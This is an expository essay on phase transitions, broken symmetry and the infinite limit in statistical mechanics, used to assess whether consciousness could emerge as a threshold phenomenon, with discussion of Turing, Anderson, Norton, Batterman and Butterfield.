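# Phase transitions and the physics of emergence as a model for minds

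## What a phase transition is and how it came to be compared with minds

A phase transition is a change in the collective state of a system with many parts, such as the freezing of water or the loss of magnetism in hot iron. The parts themselves stay the same, as ice and steam are made of identical water molecules that are held together differently. Strictly speaking, physicists reserve the term for changes that become mathematically sharp as the number of parts goes to infinity. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some scientists have wondered whether minds arise in a similar way, with thought, memory or even experience appearing in a large network of simple units somewhat as hardness appears when water freezes.

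### Water and magnets

Ice, liquid water and steam are phases, meaning states in which a material has uniform properties that change only gradually as conditions change. A control parameter is a quantity that moves the material from one phase to another when it changes, such as temperature in a kitchen. Pressure can also be a control parameter, which is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. To tell the phases apart, physicists look for an order parameter, a measurable quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other.

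A magnet is the clearest example. Many of its electrons act like tiny bar magnets, which physicists call spins. When the material is hot, the spins point in every direction and cancel out. Below a temperature called the critical point, more spins point one way than the other, and the surplus is the magnetization, which is the order parameter. The magnetization grows smoothly from zero as the magnet cools below the critical point, so the transition is continuous. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the critical point of a fridge magnet as about 450°C.

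Boiling at ordinary pressure is different because the density drops by a factor of about 1,600 in a single step. While the water boils, its temperature stays constant because the heat from the stove goes into turning liquid to vapor. This is a first-order transition, one in which the order parameter (here a difference in density) jumps. Water can also undergo a continuous transition. At higher pressures the densities of liquid and steam are closer together, and at about 374°C and 218 times atmospheric pressure they become equal. Near that point the difference in density shrinks to zero much as magnetization does in a heated magnet, an example of what physicists call universality.

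First-order transitions often show hysteresis, meaning that the forward and reverse changes happen at different values of the control parameter. Ice melts at 0°C, but very clean water that is cooled gently can stay liquid many degrees below that until a jolt or a speck of dust makes it freeze. Whether water at −5°C is solid or liquid therefore depends on its history as well as its temperature.

Phase transitions can occur without heat or matter, as in a random network. Rizi describes a set of N points in which any two are linked with probability p. When p is small, the points form scattered clumps. Above a critical value of p, at which each point has one link on average, a single giant cluster contains a definite fraction of the points. Here p is the control parameter, and the fraction of points in the giant cluster is the order parameter. Anyone who thinks of the brain as a network might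 well wonder whether it has similar transitions.

### New compared with what?

Water is wet, although a single water molecule is not. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) takes such novelty, a property of the whole that the parts lack, as the defining characteristic of an emergent property. McKenzie also reviews other features that people often associate with emergence, such as discontinuity, and concludes that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty. So a sudden jump in some measurement does not prove that a new kind of property has appeared, and a new property might appear gradually.

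Novelty alone is a weak requirement, though. Chalmers (2002) remarks in *Varieties of Emergence* that filing cabinets and decks of cards have properties that none of their parts has. Philosophers usually require more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* treats emergence as dependence on the parts combined with some autonomy from them. Philosophers disagree about how much autonomy, and Chalmers distinguishes two answers.

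A property is weakly emergent if it is new or surprising but follows in principle from the facts about the parts. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders move across the grid. Few people would guess this from the rules, but anyone can confirm it by applying them step by step.

A property is strongly emergent if it does not follow, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. Basic laws beyond those of physics would then have to connect the property to the parts.

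Some writers treat phase transitions as a model of emergence, while others treat them as a triumph of reduction, the derivation of a higher-level theory from a lower-level one. In *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that both camps are right because they are making different comparisons. One compares a few molecules with a great many, describing both in molecular terms. The other compares the molecular description of a great many molecules, which uses their positions and momenta, with the thermodynamic description of the same molecules, which uses only bulk quantities such as pressure, density and temperature.

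In the first comparison, between few components and many, the melting of ice counts as new. One molecule cannot melt, and a loose cluster of three or four has no sharp melting point, however closely one studies it. A sharp melting point requires an enormous number of molecules, each pulling on its neighbors, which pull on theirs. Norton illustrates the same point with a well-known failure of mean-field theory, which follows a few components and replaces all the others with their average effect. The theory fails near a critical point because the departures from the average are what matter there.

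Large collections of molecules don't always show this kind of novelty. The pressure of a thin gas is the average push of one molecule on the wall multiplied by the number of molecules, so you can work it out by studying a few of them. Since some properties can be predicted this way, the claim that melting is different is a substantive one.

For the second comparison, we keep all the molecules and write down the energy E of every arrangement they could take. Statistical mechanics gives each arrangement a weight of e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. The sum of the weights is called the partition function, Z, and the quantity −kT ln Z is the free energy. The phase with the lower free energy is the stable one. Orderly, icy arrangements have low energy and are favoured at low temperatures. Disorderly arrangements have higher energy, but there are vastly more of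 them, and their number matters more as T rises. Ice melts at the temperature where the two free energies are equal. For real water the sum is far too large to do by hand, but physicists can simulate a few thousand model molecules on a computer, and the model ice melts. The calculation uses only the molecules, the forces between them and the rules of statistics.

Melting is weakly emergent because it is new relative to a few molecules but derivable from all of them. Norton adds that the derivation gives a close approximation of the thermodynamic theory, not the theory itself. In thermodynamics, the entropy, or disorder, of a closed system never decreases, whereas the molecular theory implies only that a decrease is extremely improbable. Norton reasonably still counts this as a successful reduction.

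Norton also observes that the comparison of few with many has received little attention in the debate about mind and brain. It deserves more, because the two comparisons are easily confused there. When we say that a brain is conscious but no single neuron is, we are comparing few with many. This leaves open whether the facts about experience follow from a complete description of all the neurons and their connections.

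Consciousness here means having experience, in the sense that there is something it is like to be the system. A thermostat responds to heat, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be one. Chalmers believes that consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. His first reason is that a color-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains apparently still could not deduce what it is like to see red. His second is that a world physically identical to ours but without experience seems logically coherent. Both arguments rest on judgments about what one could deduce or coherently conceive, and many philosophers do not share those judgments. But no one has yet derived experience from physical facts, as physicists have done for melting.

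### Turing's atomic pile

Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, applied the idea of a physical threshold to minds in his paper on whether machines can think (Turing, 1950). He was answering an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace's writing in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. On this view, a machine responds to an idea a person puts into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string after the hammer has hit it. Turing also used the comparison of an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were first called (U.S. Department of Energy, *The First Reactor*, 1982). When a neutron enters a pile below critical size from outside, it causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a big enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing then asked, "Is there a corresponding phenomenon for minds,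 and is there one for machines?"

He thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion are supercritical, so that a single idea may set off a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He left open whether a machine could be made supercritical, and conceded that he did not claim the passage was a convincing argument.

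Turing's quantity is the number of ideas a mind produces for each idea it receives. It does not involve experience, and he did not suggest that a mind becomes supercritical by getting bigger. A page or so later, he put the brain's storage capacity at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 to do well at his imitation game, and described the remaining problem as mainly one of programming.

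In a pile, by contrast, size does drive the change. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, some are absorbed without splitting one, and some escape through the surface. *Statement of the Problem*, a chapter of the US government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, explains why size matters. Escape depends on the surface, which for a sphere grows as the square of the radius, while splitting and wasteful absorption happen throughout the volume, which grows as the cube. Doubling the radius gives four times the surface but eight times the uranium, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At the critical size, the pile produces neutrons as fast as it loses them.

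A standard approximation for a bare sphere of radius R makes this exact enough to use. Let k∞ be the number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, in an imaginary pile so large that none escape, and let M be a length that measures how far neutrons typically wander. The real pile then has

k = k∞ / (1 + π²M²/R²),

and k reaches 1 when R = πM/√(k∞ − 1). If k∞ is 1 or less, no amount of building will help. Size can only tip the balance in a material that already multiplies neutrons.

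Both k∞ and M depend on the small-scale make-up of the pile and hardly at all on its size. Alvin Weinberg and L. C. Noderer therefore compute the critical size of a whole pile from these two numbers in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Theory of Neutron Chain Reactions*. So the existence of a threshold in a pile does not support strong emergence.

Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago tracked their pile's approach to the critical threshold as they built it. In the fall of 1942 they stacked graphite bricks in layers, with lumps of uranium in every second layer, and each night they left a piece of indium foil near the center to measure how radioactive it became. According to the appendix on the pile in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity and plotted the result against the number of layers. The line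 fell toward zero, and the pile would become critical at the layer where the line reached it. This happened at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. With all the neutron absorbers removed, the multiplication factor k was about 1.0006.

At that figure, a thousand neutrons led to 1,000.6, which is slower growth than Turing suggests when he describes a disturbance that grows until it destroys the pile. With one control rod a centimeter past the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double. The first run, on December 2, 1942, reached half a watt, so crossing a threshold can be hard to notice without the right instrument.

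The pile and the kettle also differ in what drives the change. The pile's control parameter is size, so it crosses over as bricks are added. Water boils because of its temperature, which is the same for a bucket as for a cup, and the vast number of molecules only makes the change sharp. The idea that brains became conscious by growing larger resembles the pile, while the idea that a brain of fixed size gains and loses consciousness on waking and falling asleep is closer to the kettle.

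### From memory to experience

Later writers drew comparisons with magnets more than with reactors. In 1955 B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley compared memory with magnetic hysteresis, the tendency of a magnet to keep its direction after the field that set it is removed. Little (1974) went further, showing mathematically that, on certain assumptions, lasting patterns of activity in a network of neurons are directly analogous to the ordered phase of the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which every spin points either up or down. He linked these patterns with short-term memory but made no claim about what remembering feels like.

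The comparison with consciousness is more recent and more tentative. Rizi suggests that if there is enough evidence that consciousness or thought results from well-defined critical phenomena, it could in principle arise in silicon as well as in neurons. Rizi also warns that the origin of life from chemistry does not fit neatly into the physics of phase transitions, although some physicists have claimed that it does.

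The most basic version of the proposal is that consciousness appears when a network of simple units crosses a threshold. Whether a given case supports the proposal depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What is the order parameter? There has to be something to measure that is zero on one side of the threshold and nonzero on the other. Magnetization is easy to measure. For experience, researchers have to make do with what people report or with some feature of brain activity, and then argue that it tracks the real thing.

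2. What drives the change? It might be temperature, the number of links, the dose of a drug, or the sheer number of units.

3. What does large size contribute? It may push the system over the threshold, as in the pile, or it may only sharpen a change that something else brings about, as in the kettle. It may also do neither.

4. Can one derive the new property from the parts? For melting the answer is yes. If Chalmers is right, the answer for consciousness is no, but that would not rule out a threshold. He thinks that laws of nature tie states of consciousness to states of the brain, and such a law could perfectly well have a sharp step in it. The physics of phase transitions might then locate the step correctly and still not explain why there is any experience on the far side.

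## Broken symmetry: from the ammonia molecule to the magnet

The best-known argument that size brings new properties is *More Is Different* (1972), a short article by Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories who worked on magnets and superconductors. Anderson started with a four-atom molecule and worked up to a crystal, asking at each step whether the object has the same symmetry as the laws that govern it. A thing has a symmetry if it looks the same from different viewpoints, as a ball does from every angle. The laws that hold atoms together single out no place or direction in space and, apart from effects too weak to matter here, do not distinguish left from right. Most objects are less symmetrical than these laws, a mismatch physicists call broken symmetry.

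### From ammonia to a crystal

An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens slightly positive, so the molecule should have an electric dipole moment, meaning a positive end and a negative end. This puzzled Anderson as a graduate student, because his professor was proving that nothing in a stationary state (one that does not change in time) has a dipole moment.

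Both were right, because the pyramid keeps turning inside out. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens about 3 × 10^10 times a second by quantum tunneling, which lets a particle cross a barrier it lacks the energy to climb.

To see why a stationary state has to be symmetrical, call the two pyramids L and R. They are mirror images, so they have the same energy E. Quantum mechanics also allows combinations of the two. Because tunneling links L to R, the states with a definite energy are L + R, with energy E − Δ/2, and L − R, with energy E + Δ/2. Each contains L and R equally, so the dipole moments cancel. A molecule that starts as pure L is a combination of these two states, and it swings to R and back Δ/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. For ammonia, the measured gap Δ corresponds to about 2.4 × 10^10 swings a second, close to Anderson's figure.

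So the theorem matters in practice only if Δ is large enough for the inversion to be noticeable. Anderson's next example was phosphine, which has the same pyramid shape as ammonia but with phosphorus in place of nitrogen. He said it inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate, but that figure is badly wrong. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, calculated a gap equivalent to roughly three inversions a second, about ten billion times slower than ammonia, and noted that more than 80 years of attempts had failed to detect it. McKenzie explains that phosphine's energy barrier is about 1.5 electronvolts, against 0.22 for ammonia, and that the gap shrinks roughly exponentially as the barrier gets higher and wider.

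The correction helps Anderson in one way, since symmetry stops determining a molecule's observed shape much sooner than he thought. But phosphine has four atoms, just like ammonia. It keeps its pyramid shape because its inversion barrier is higher, so the number of atoms does not yet explain the difference.

Nobody had seen the molecule invert with fluorine in place of the hydrogens, though Anderson expected that it would in a reasonable time. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never inverts, either by tunneling or by thermal jostling at normal temperatures. Living things make all their sugar with the same handedness. A chemist who makes it from scratch gets equal numbers of left- and right-handed molecules, so the symmetry survives on average even though each molecule breaks it.

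In crystals, the number of atoms does matter. Some crystals have a dipole moment in every repeating unit, with all the moments pointing the same way. The reversed crystal would have exactly the same energy, but Anderson says that no thermal or quantum effect could turn one into the other in a time comparable to the age of the universe. The theorem still holds for the crystal, but it describes what would happen over a time too long for anyone to observe.

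Large size also makes the symmetrical state extremely fragile. Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel (2019), in *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking*, calculate this for a cubic centimeter of iron, which contains about 4 × 10^22 atoms. Because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, the iron's exact lowest-energy state extends evenly over all of space. Yet a pull of 10^-21 newtons per centimeter of displacement, about the weakest anyone could measure, would confine the iron to within 2 × 10^-12 meters, roughly a hundredth of the distance between its atoms. As the number of atoms N grows, the disturbance needed to pick out one state shrinks as 1/N, and the chance of tunneling to another falls as e^(−N). Both effects appear well before N is infinite, though philosophers dispute what the infinite limit adds.

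McKenzie points out that even ammonia usually has a definite shape, because in a dense or warm gas its surroundings destroy the combination of L and R.

### Reduction without construction

Anderson fully accepts the reductionist hypothesis, that everything, including the workings of our minds, obeys the same fundamental laws. He rejects the constructionist hypothesis, which people often assume along with it. Being able to reduce everything to simple laws, he writes, "does not imply the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe." He was arguing against the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who had divided research into the search for fundamental laws and the work of applying them. Anderson replied that psychology is not applied biology, because each level of complexity needs new concepts and new laws, and finding them is as fundamental as anything particle physicists do.

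His main evidence is superconductivity, the ability of some metals to carry current without resistance when cold enough. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed for about 30 years before John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published an explanation in 1957. It involves a broken symmetry that is hard to picture. The electrons form pairs, and all the pairs share one quantum phase, something like the angle of a clock hand. The symmetry is broken because the laws allow every angle equally but the metal has a particular one.

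By itself, the 30-year delay in explaining superconductivity shows only that the problem was difficult for physicists. They eventually derived superconductivity from laws they already had, which makes it weakly emergent. Anderson himself says only that building up from the laws is "all but impossible."

His challenge to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics, without first assuming a pyramid, is also out of date. McKenzie replies that the full equations for small molecules can now be solved in practice, and that the most likely positions of the nuclei show the molecule's shape. Ammonia has two such arrangements, one for each orientation of the pyramid. For a molecule of three deuterium nuclei, a full calculation by Lang and colleagues gave a triangle, as experiments do.

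Anderson is more persuasive about the atomic nucleus. Some nuclei behave as if they were shaped like footballs, but there is no rigorous way to define the shape of three or four or ten particles moving around each other. Physicists recognized the football shape because they knew how a large body of that shape would behave. Without that knowledge, a computer could have solved the equations and nobody would have known what to look for in the output. I take the defensible core of the thesis to be that the laws do not supply the concepts we need to understand their consequences.

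Mainwood (2006), in *Is More Different?*, argues against most commentators that Anderson and his followers were making a claim about the properties themselves, not just about how to do research. That may well be what they meant, but the superconductivity story doesn't establish the claim. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* gives a better reason to think that the laws leave something out. It stresses that a thing can obey laws without being determined by them. The amino acids in living things all have one handedness, although the laws make the mirror image equally likely. Explaining which one we got also requires some history. But that history consists of facts about where the parts were and what they were doing, so this is not strong emergence either.

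### How a magnet ends up pointing one way

A simple magnet shows where the missing fact comes in. Take N spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and let m be their average, the magnetization. In mean-field theory each spin responds only to this average, so its energy is −Jm if it points up and +Jm if it points down, where J is the strength of the coupling. Weighting the two options by e^(−E/kT), as in the calculation for melting ice, gives an average for that spin of tanh(Jm/kT). But the spin is a typical one, so its average has to be m itself. Writing Tc for J/k gives

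m = tanh(m·Tc/T).

The curve on the right leaves zero with slope Tc/T and then bends over. Above Tc the slope is less than 1, so the curve meets the straight line m only at m = 0. Below Tc it starts out steeper than the line and crosses it once on each side of zero. These crossings are at about ±0.17 when T = 0.99 Tc, ±0.71 at 0.8 Tc, and ±0.96 at 0.5 Tc.

Zero is still a solution below Tc, but it is unstable. At 0.8 Tc, putting m = 0.1 into the right-hand side gives 0.124, and putting that back in gives 0.154. Repeating this step eventually gives 0.71, or −0.71 if the starting value is −0.1.

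The equation doesn't determine the sign of the magnetization m, since if m is a solution then so is −m. As Beekman and colleagues have their students prove, the average magnetization of a finite magnet with no outside field is exactly zero at every temperature, because reversing all the spins in any arrangement leaves its energy unchanged. The sign has to come from a stray field or from a chance surplus of spins in one direction as the magnet cools.

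The field can be extremely weak. If it lowers the energy of each up spin by ε and raises that of each down spin by the same amount, the odds in favor of up are e^(2Nmε/kT) to 1. If ε is a billionth of a billionth of kT, the odds are almost exactly even for a hundred spins, but about 10^61 to 1 for 10^20 spins at 0.8 Tc.

Having many spins also keeps the magnet from reversing. To reverse, it has to pass through m = 0, and at 0.8 Tc the probability of that state, relative to m = 0.71, falls roughly as e^(−0.036N). That is about 3 percent for a hundred spins and 10^-156 for ten thousand. Real magnets can reverse over a lower free-energy barrier, when a small flipped patch spreads, but that barrier also rises with size. So temperature drives the transition, as in the kettle, but in the magnet large numbers also make the outcome last.

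### Rigidity

If you push one end of a ruler, the other end moves. This is surprising because each atom exerts appreciable forces only on nearby atoms, and pushing on one side of a pool of water doesn't move the whole pool.

Anderson and Stein (1981), in *Broken Symmetry, Emergent Properties, Dissipative Structures, Life*, explain the ruler's rigidity by its broken symmetry. The laws of physics allow a crystal to sit anywhere, so shifting all of it takes no energy. Shifting one part relative to another does take energy, because the atoms are no longer at their equilibrium spacing. If θ is the local position of the lattice, the energy has no term in θ but has one proportional to (dθ/dx)², which is smallest when θ is the same everywhere. If θ changes at one end, the rest has to follow. Anderson and Stein compare the order parameter to a crankshaft.

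They treat permanent magnetism and superconductivity as rigidity of the same general kind. The direction of the magnetization takes the place of position in a magnet, and the phase of the electron pairs does so in a superconductor. Rigidity is a good example of what Anderson means by "different," and like melting, it is weakly emergent.

### Anderson on life, computers and minds

Anderson then speculated openly about whether living things break further symmetries. DNA is regular enough for a cell to read, like a line of type, but its contents vary from place to place. He called this "information-bearing crystallinity" and thought it essential to life. He also noted that living things are often regular in time, and mentioned theories of growth and memory that rely on regular pulses. He observed that spoken language handles information through ordering in time, and that all computing machines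 use timed pulses.

After that, he says, we have to stop talking about decreasing symmetry and start talking about increasing complication. He warns that there may be "no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in many-body physics and how it appears in the truly complex cultural and biological cases, except that taking a system apart is generally much easier than building it up.

Anderson mentions consciousness explicitly in his later work. He and Stein say that we most want to know whether life, "and then consciousness," can arise from inanimate matter, and that the theory of broken symmetry doesn't answer this. The theory covers systems in equilibrium, such as a magnet left alone at a fixed temperature, but a living thing has to use energy constantly to maintain its structure. Fluids heated from below form regular rolls, which look like broken symmetry, but Anderson and Stein argue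 that such driven patterns lack the stability and rigidity of crystals and tend toward chaos. They found no theory of driven systems comparable to the one for magnets.

Anderson (1989), in *Theoretical Paradigms for the Sciences of Complexity*, wrote that broken symmetry proves that emergence exists but does not extend straightforwardly to the origin of life. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) listed life and consciousness as emergent properties when explaining the term, and cautioned enthusiasts against forcing different subjects together. He did not offer a theory of consciousness as a phase transition in either paper.

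### Which symmetry would a conscious state break?

Anyone who wants to go further than Anderson did should be able to name the symmetry. There are a few candidates.

After ammonia, the obvious symmetry for a mind to break would be the one between left and right. *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness* (2020) considers whether mirror-image states of a perfectly symmetrical brain or network would have different experiences. If they did, consciousness would supply an absolute way of telling left from right, which classical physics lacks. That is possible but would be surprising, so the paper favors identical experiences. This doesn't quite rule out left-right symmetry as a candidate, since a magnet pointing up is just as magnetized as one pointing down. A stronger objection is that the differences between the two sides of a brain persist during sleep.

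Water molecules are small electric dipoles, and the laws of physics give them no preferred direction. According to *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion*, Herbert Fröhlich suggested that this rotational symmetry is the dominant one in biological systems, and his suggestion led to a series of quantum field theories of the brain. *Nonlinear brain dynamics as macroscopic manifestation of underlying many-body field dynamics* describes order in the brain as broken symmetry, and anesthesia and deep sleep as the restoration of that symmetry.

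The usual objection is that the brain is too warm, wet and noisy for quantum order on this scale, and the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that such order would last about 10^-20 seconds. *Holographic Brain Theory*, which defends these models, replies that Tegmark used the wrong mass for the water molecules and ignored the energy that a living brain takes in. Even if that reply is correct, it shows only that the order could survive. To show that dipole order is the order parameter of consciousness, someone would have to measure it appearing as people wake and vanishing as they lose consciousness. *Consciousness as an Emergent Phenomenon*, which is sympathetic to quantum theories, concedes that the evidence for them is indirect.

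The symmetry between past and future is the candidate with the most supporting data. Brain activity is more irreversible the easier it is to tell when a recording of it is played backward. *The temporal asymmetry of cortical dynamics as a signature of brain states* compared five states and found irreversibility highest in wakefulness and lowest in deep anesthesia. *The lack of temporal brain dynamics asymmetry* found a similar decrease in irreversibility in brain scans of patients with disorders of consciousness.

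These measurements may prove useful in the clinic. But irreversibility doesn't fall to zero even under anesthesia, because a living brain still burns energy. It also occurs outside brains, as in a candle flame. And the symmetry is broken differently than in a magnet. A magnet that points up could equally well have pointed down, but a waking brain could not equally well have run backward.

Anderson's hint about regular pulses has a different problem. A steady rhythm does break a symmetry, because it makes some moments different from others. But in the same comparison of five brain states, wakefulness is associated with asynchronous activity, and patterns become more synchronous toward deep anesthesia, so by this measure the unconscious brain looks more ordered than the waking one.

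A threshold doesn't require a broken symmetry, because boiling has none. But Anderson and Stein point out that a symmetry is either present or absent, so two phases that differ in symmetry always have a sharp boundary between them. Water and steam have the same symmetry, and you can turn water into steam without boiling it by raising the pressure, heating the water, and then lowering the pressure, on a path that goes around the point where their densities become equal. The density changes a great deal along the way but never jumps. If consciousness breaks no symmetry, there could be a similar route around its threshold, along which a system becomes conscious gradually, even if falling asleep or going under anesthesia happens to follow the route with the jump.

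## Boiling in a finite kettle: what the infinite limit proves

Physicists can derive a sharp boundary between two phases, but only by assuming infinitely many parts. A liter of water has a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10^25, so on the strictest definition the water in a kettle never undergoes a phase transition. Some philosophers conclude that statistical mechanics can't derive boiling from a finite number of molecules. If that were right, people who think experience can't be derived from the parts of a brain could cite boiling as a precedent.

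### Four statements that conflict

The partition function Z of a magnet with N spins is a sum of 2^N terms of the form e^(−E/kT), one for each arrangement of the spins. Each term varies smoothly with temperature above absolute zero, with no jumps or corners in it or any of its derivatives. Because the number of terms is finite, their sum is smooth too, and so is its logarithm, since Z is always positive. The free energy −kT ln Z therefore has no sharp features, and neither does any quantity obtained by differentiating it, such as the magnetization. For water, an integral replaces the sum, with the same result.

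The textbook definition of a phase transition is a singularity in the free energy, a point where some derivative of it jumps or becomes infinite. In 1944 Lars Onsager derived such a singularity directly from the partition function Z for a two-dimensional Ising magnet. He took the thermodynamic limit, letting the number of spins N go to infinity at fixed density, because an infinite sum of smooth terms need not be smooth.

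Two coupled spins show what stands in the way when N is finite. Suppose a field lowers the energy of an up spin by ε and raises that of a down spin by ε, and write z for e^(−2ε/kT), so that z = 1 means no field. Apart from a factor that is never zero,

Z = 1 + cz + z²,

where c lies between 0 and 2 and shrinks as the coupling gets stronger. The free energy can be singular only where Z is zero, and no positive z makes it zero. The solutions are complex numbers at distance 1 from the origin. C. N. Yang and T. D. Lee proved that the zeros of larger Ising magnets lie on the same circle. As Menon and Callender explain in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, the zeros crowd together as N grows but touch the positive real axis only in the limit.

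Callender (2001), in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously*, turned the problem into four statements that cannot all be true:

1. Real systems have finitely many particles.
2. Real systems undergo phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs when the partition function gives rise to a singularity.
4. Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions by way of the partition function.

Everyone in the debate accepts that real systems have a finite number of particles. The physicist Leo Kadanoff came close to denying that real phase transitions exist. He wrote that they "cannot occur in finite systems," a remark that Palacios quotes in an early version of *Phase Transitions*, and elsewhere called them in some sense "products of the human imagination." Norton warns against taking such remarks literally, because if finite systems could not undergo phase transitions, watching ice melt would refute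 the atomic theory of matter.

Callender rejects the definition. He thinks it rests on too literal a reading of the sharp jumps in thermodynamics, which are only a very good description of slightly blurred changes. Mainwood replaces the definition with one that covers finite systems. The philosopher Robert Batterman keeps the definition and accepts that real systems undergo phase transitions, but denies that the statistical mechanics of finite systems can fully describe them.

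### How blurred is a finite transition?

The mean-field magnet, in which every spin responds to the average of all the others, is simple enough for us to work out the blurring. Let t = (T − Tc)/Tc be the relative distance from the critical temperature. Close to Tc, the probability of finding magnetization m is proportional to

e^(−N(tm²/2 + m⁴/12)).

At Tc, t is zero and only the m⁴ term is left. The magnetization then typically fluctuates over a range where Nm⁴ is around 1, so its size is of order N^(−1/4). Away from Tc, the tm² term takes over once t is about as large as m², which is of order N^(−1/2). Within that distance of Tc, the magnet is neither clearly ordered nor clearly disordered.

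| Number of spins N | Relative width of the blurred region | Typical magnetization at Tc | Response to a weak field at Tc (single spin = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 120 |
| 8.6 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^−6 | 0.002 | 340,000 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The third row is a calculation using the number of neurons in a human brain, not a model of the brain. Neurons aren't spins that all pull equally on each other, a living brain is not in equilibrium, and nobody knows what would correspond to temperature. Neurons may not even be the right units to count for N. If the relevant units were ten thousand groups of neurons, the width would be 0.01.

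For a lump of iron with 10^22 atoms, the same formula gives a width of 10^−11. Iron loses its magnetism at 1,043 kelvin, so the blurred region would be about a hundred-millionth of a degree wide. Real iron follows a slightly different power of N because its atoms interact mainly with their neighbors, but Menon and Callender note that the blurring in such systems still shrinks as an inverse power of size.

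A first-order transition sharpens even faster. Keep the magnet at 0.8 Tc, where its magnetization is about 0.71 up or down, and sweep a weak field from down to up. The average magnetization is then roughly

0.71 × tanh(0.71Nε/kT).

When ε is a thousandth of kT, this is 0.05 for a hundred spins, 0.43 for a thousand and 0.71 for ten thousand. The switch from down to up happens over a range of fields proportional to 1/N. It is continuous for any finite N, but as N grows it soon becomes too steep for an instrument to distinguish from a jump.

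### Batterman's case for the infinite

Batterman argues that it makes no sense to say a finite system approximates a singularity, however much its curve steepens. He calls a limit singular "if the behavior in the limit is of a fundamentally different character" from the behavior near it, a definition Palacios quotes in *Phase Transitions*. A system gets closer to an ordinary limit, as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 get closer to 1, but a smooth curve doesn't become partly discontinuous as it gets steeper.

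He also claims that liquid and vapor are different in kind, and that "thermodynamics is correct to characterize phase transitions as real physical discontinuities." If water really changes discontinuously when it boils, and the statistical mechanics of finite systems contains only smooth functions, then the theory leaves out something real, which would make boiling emergent in a demanding sense.

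Batterman's other argument is about explanation. Physicists explain universality, the similar behavior of fluids and magnets near their critical points, with methods that he says work only for an infinite system. So even someone who doubts that water's properties really jump when it boils might have to accept that universality can't be explained without the infinite limit.

### What happens before infinity

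Jeremy Butterfield answers the argument about approximation with a toy function, a simplified version of the magnet in a changing field. The function g is −1 when x is below −1/N and +1 when x is above 1/N, with a straight line of slope N in between. As N grows, g gets closer and closer to a step, but it has no jump for any finite N, however large. It has one only in the limit. The limit seems mysterious only if we consider whether g has a jump and ignore how g itself approaches the step.

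This reply seems right to me. The yes-or-no question leaves out the information that shows a system approaching the limit. Physicists measure the magnetization or the density, and those quantities do approach their limiting values.

In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) defines emergence as behavior that is novel and robust compared with some comparison class, and reduction as deduction. Under these definitions, the two are compatible. One can deduce strictly novel behavior, the singularity, by taking N to infinity. A weaker but still vivid novelty, the very steep change, appears at finite N, and only this weaker kind is physically real. In *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, Butterfield and Bouatta (2011) use the Lee–Yang zeros as their main example of the deduction. Butterfield adds that his examples become unrealistic at enormous but finite values of N. A large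 enough body of water, for instance, would collapse under its own gravity.

Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, objects to talking about an infinite system at all. He distinguishes an approximation, an inexact description of the real system, from an idealization, a different system studied in its place. His example is heat flowing between two bodies. If 100 units of heat pass from a body at temperature 10 to one at 9, the flow creates 1.11 units of entropy. If the colder body is at 9.999 instead, the same amount of heat takes a thousand times as long to pass but creates only 0.001 units. As the temperatures get closer, the entropy created tends to zero while the heat transferred stays at 100 units. No process fits this limit exactly, because no heat flows between bodies at equal temperatures, but the limit describes slow processes very well.

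Norton reads most uses of the thermodynamic limit in the same way. Physicists follow a property as N grows and write down the value it approaches, which doesn't require them to believe in an infinite kettle. Systems that are actually infinite can behave strangely. An infinite crystal, modeled as masses joined by springs, can stay still for any length of time and then start to move without a cause, because disturbances can arrive from infinitely far away. Physicists wouldn't want to attribute this behavior to a real crystal just because the limit is convenient.

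As for real discontinuities, Menon and Callender look at how a vapor actually condenses. When you compress it past the point where liquid becomes the stable phase, chance fluctuations first form small droplets, rather than the whole vapor turning to liquid at once. A droplet's surface raises the free energy and its volume lowers it, so, as in the atomic pile, the outcome depends on size. Small droplets shrink, and those above a critical radius grow. Finite computer models of magnets show the same process, with patches of flipped spins in place of droplets. A pressure–volume diagram appears to show a jump because it leaves out this process.

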